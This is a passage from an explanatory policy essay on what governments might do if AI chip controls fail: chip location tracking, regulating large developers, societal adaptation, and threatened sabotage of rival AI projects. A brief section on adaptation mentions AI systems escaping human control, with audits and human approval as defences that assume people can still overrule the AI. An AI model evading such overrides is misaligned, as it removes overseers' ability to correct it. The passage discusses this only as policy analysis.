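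This advantage shrinks when the AI serves the public, because its records include what people have typed about their health, marriages and legal problems. Scher would have software read the records and involve people only when necessary, but even a very accurate system would expose a lot of private messages. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day and the software wrongly flags one in 100,000. Reviewers would have to read 10,000 innocent conversations every day, many of them probably from programmers and scientists whose ordinary work resembles restricted research.

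A government could limit the intrusion by closely monitoring only AI developers' own research agents and the public models most capable of AI research. That would miss people who run a capable open model on their own machines. To check how they use it, officials would have to monitor or search private computers, which raises the same objections as monitoring their owners.

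## What else could governments and developers do?

Automated research would weaken both algorithmic secrecy and the tracking of experts, so a government whose chip controls had failed would want other options. It could keep part of the controls working, regulate companies instead of models, prepare society for the spread of dangerous capabilities, or threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

### Keeping part of chip control

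Governments may still be able to find most AI chips even if they can't find all of them. Barnett recommends requiring the next generation of AI chips to prove where they are. A chip could do this by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but couldn't make it seem closer. Barnett wants the check to be always on and chips to stop working if they fail it, because an owner could switch off an optional check before moving the chip.

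The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips through inspections, written statements or signals from the chips themselves. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

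Tracking would help against future smuggling but would do nothing about chips already sold. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip had tracking, older chips would make up 38% of capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. This falling share would help a government that cares about relative strength, but it would be much less helpful for a treaty, because the number of untracked chips would fall only as they wore out.

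Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports its location. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and the company denied having built any.

Barnett would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would keep the chips in a few big data centres, and a provider can cut off a customer more easily than a government can take back a chip that someone has bought. But customers can divide their work to avoid checks. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that if providers must check identities only above a certain amount of compute, evaders know how small to make each piece.

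New production is easier to monitor than chips already in use, because few factories make advanced chips. To keep that number small, Barnett recommends restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, or at least allowing them only to countries likely to accept inspections later. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so the number could stay small for a long time. But that depends on China, which is building its own chip industry and has no reason to leave production to other countries.

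Lowering thresholds gains the least time. Halving the draft treaty's sixteen-chip limit four times would bring it down to a single chip, the lowest possible limit. If the compute needed to train a given model fell 3-fold a year, this would delay the date when an unregistered cluster could train it by 2.5 years. At 60-fold a year, the delay would be only eight months. Barnett thinks this kind of governance would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

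### Regulating developers instead of models

Training compute was already an unreliable way to identify dangerous models in 2024. That September, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

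Training compute is also hard to define. A regulator must decide whether to count a run that failed, or the compute that one model used to write training data for another. Automated research makes this harder. A company could use a very large model to discover a better design, then use that design to train a small model. The small model may be more dangerous than the large one and still fall below the compute threshold.

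Their alternative is entity-based regulation, which covers a company because of its own characteristics rather than those of a particular model. They suggest, for example, covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Spending changes more slowly than models do, and an official with no technical training can track it. A developer might split itself into several companies to stay under the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

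Regulating companies, rather than their models or methods, fits well with secrecy because the rules can require a company to protect its secrets and watch for disloyal staff. A rule about models does not cover a company that leaves a valuable method unguarded, and a rule that describes methods may reveal them.

Capability-based regulation would instead apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, however little compute was used to train it. This is closer to what people worry about. But developers find such abilities by testing for them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by bad results would give companies a reason not to test. They add that abilities are hardest to measure during training, when some of the risks may first appear. A sensible combination would use a company's size to decide whether it must test its models,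 and the results to decide what it must do next.

American law is moving partly in this direction. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counts three states with laws on how frontier developers manage safety, and says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a proposal for a federal law. California's law, signed in September 2025, uses both kinds of trigger. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. ARI also says the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria, which leaves developers with little idea what to test for.

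None of these laws would catch a small developer that nobody has heard of. At the prices that Sastry and colleagues cite, the computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $500 million. If compute needs fell 10-fold a year, someone could match the result two years later for $5 million, which is 1/200 of the suggested spending trigger. If they fell 3-fold a year, reaching that price would take just over four years. A group spending that little may publish no accounts and be in another country.

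Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this question. Strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models would endanger personal liberty, and they doubt such rules would work for long without close international cooperation. They do recommend heavy spending to make essential services harder to attack.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of preparation "adaptation", which means reducing the harm from a given AI capability without changing who has it. The paper describes five steps that lead to harm: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Chip controls and secrecy act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the last three.

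Suppose terrorists could use AI to attack the computers that run a power grid. Society can respond in three ways, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes an attack less likely, for instance through agreements between countries to track down and prosecute attackers. Defence stops an attack from succeeding, by using AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Remedy limits the damage, with backup power for hospitals and practice at restarting the grid. None of these measures requires knowing who trained the model or how many chips they used, so they help whichever way chip controls fail.

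Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, adds an argument about timing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She separates two aims that people often confuse. One is to limit who can build the most advanced systems, which take more and more chips. The other is to keep anyone from building a system with some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur engineer smallpox. The cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling.

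She compares this second aim to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium every year. Officials would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, real nuclear controls have been enormously costly even without that problem.

Toner would therefore treat the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what is coming. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier or delaying its wide release. She accepts some controls for that purpose, but not as a permanent solution.

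Software repairs show what a buffer can achieve. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in the software that hospitals and power stations use. Its developer gives software makers early access, they issue fixes, and their customers gradually install them. If the number of unrepaired systems halves every *h* months, the share still exposed after *B* months is

(1/2)^(B/h).

The table shows the result for three illustrative repair speeds. Four months is about how far the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones.

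| Time for unrepaired systems to halve | Exposed after 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 years | 89% | 71% | 50% |

Web browsers mostly update themselves, so they might belong in the top row. The controller in a power station might belong in the bottom row, because someone has to schedule a shutdown to update it. Extending the buffer from four months to a year would still leave 71% of such equipment exposed. Speeding up repairs so that the amount still exposed halves every six months would cut this to 25%. Much of the work therefore falls to the people who maintain old equipment, and Toner suggests a large programme to warn and support them. The calculation is also optimistic, since it starts when the fixes are ready and assumes that the model found every flaw.

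The most serious objection is that some attacks take far fewer resources than the defence against them. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology for this reason, and give biological weapons as their example. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and Toner includes this screening among her possible measures. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. After an attacker releases a virus, defenders may have to protect whole populations with masks, vaccines and disease monitoring, some of which take years to prepare.

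Toner would not expect adaptation to go well if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to people misusing AI, and is much less confident about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to loss of control, with defences such as audits and human approval of important decisions. Those defences assume that somebody can still overrule the AI, so they are best suited to cases where institutions gradually hand too much over to it.

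### Threatening sabotage

If a rival already has the chips, a government could threaten to wreck what the rival builds with them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend a version of this threat in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and Hendrycks had proposed it with two co-authors earlier that year. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would try to stop it first. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter fully automated AI research.

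Under MAIM, states would tell one another what they would not tolerate and respond to violations with escalating measures, from covert cyberattacks to, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. The sabotage itself is meant to stop the project, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope states would rarely need to use it. In their best case, states that know their projects are vulnerable would rather accept inspections than race, and the threat of sabotage would help enforce an agreement.

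Data centres are vulnerable. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The sites went offline and customers lost banking and payment services. Commercial data centres are large, fairly fragile and have no air defences of their own (The Conversation, 2026).

Stopping a national AI programme would be much harder than knocking out three sites. Suppose a country's compute is growing 2.6-fold a year and an attack destroys 90% of it but leaves the chip factories intact. If the country kept buying chips as planned, it would regain its pre-attack total in about eight months. Two years after the attack, it would be less than two months behind its original schedule.

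*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model that includes algorithmic progress. Also attacking chip factories works better, but it requires hitting several dozen targets in all. The defender can also recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to its leading developer. In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays the defender by at most three years. China would also hurt itself by destroying factories in Taiwan, since it relies on smuggled chips made there. These results depend on uncertain forecasts of chip production and research speed, but they suggest that sabotage can delay a determined state but not stop it.

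Critics also doubt that the threat would change anyone's behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja cite an argument by Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a rival, which would have to spend money on protection, and that a rival's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This reply is only partly convincing, because a well-protected project is also harder to watch. The threat also has to be believable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that there may always be someone who hasn't understood the threat, and an attack on a nuclear power that wasn't expecting one could start a war.

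Whether sabotage could replace chip controls depends on how the controls failed. If China had obtained millions of chips, most of them would be in large data centres, and the threat of sabotage would work about as well as it does now. If a dangerous model needed only sixteen chips, an attacker wouldn't know which site to target. A sudden improvement in methods could also weaken the threat. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise, though he thinks this unlikely because progress has been fairly steady.

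### Which of these could start now?

Some of these policies are useful even if chip controls survive, and some work against secrecy.

| Policy | Can it start now? | Is it useful if chip controls hold? | Does it conflict with secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and concentrating supply | Yes for factories and cloud services; location checks need new chips | Yes, it strengthens them | Very little, unless inspectors also examine what the chips are doing |
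| Regulating large developers | Yes, and three US states have begun | Yes | No, it can require companies to guard their methods |
| Adaptation | Yes | Yes, since chip controls never stop everything | Partly, because defenders need to know what unreleased models can do |
| Threatening sabotage | States already have some of the means | Yes, it works best while AI needs large data centres | Strongly, because rivals must be able to watch each other's projects |

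A company that keeps its training method secret may lengthen the adaptation buffer, because others take longer to catch up. But if the company also hides what the resulting model can do, nobody outside it can use that time to adapt, because they don't know what to prepare for.

The policies can also interfere with one another. Moving chips into a few large cloud data centres makes them easier to count but also to bomb, and a database of chip locations would give an attacker a list of targets. A government that feared attack might disperse or bury its chips, making it harder for other states to verify a treaty.

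Adaptation is the safest measure to begin without knowing how chip controls will turn out, because repaired software and stockpiled masks are useful in any case. But it is slow because thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments have to act. Location checks need the cooperation of only a few chip designers, but delay matters because chips sold without the checks will probably never have them. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips sold in the next twelve months will have more computing power than all those now in use.
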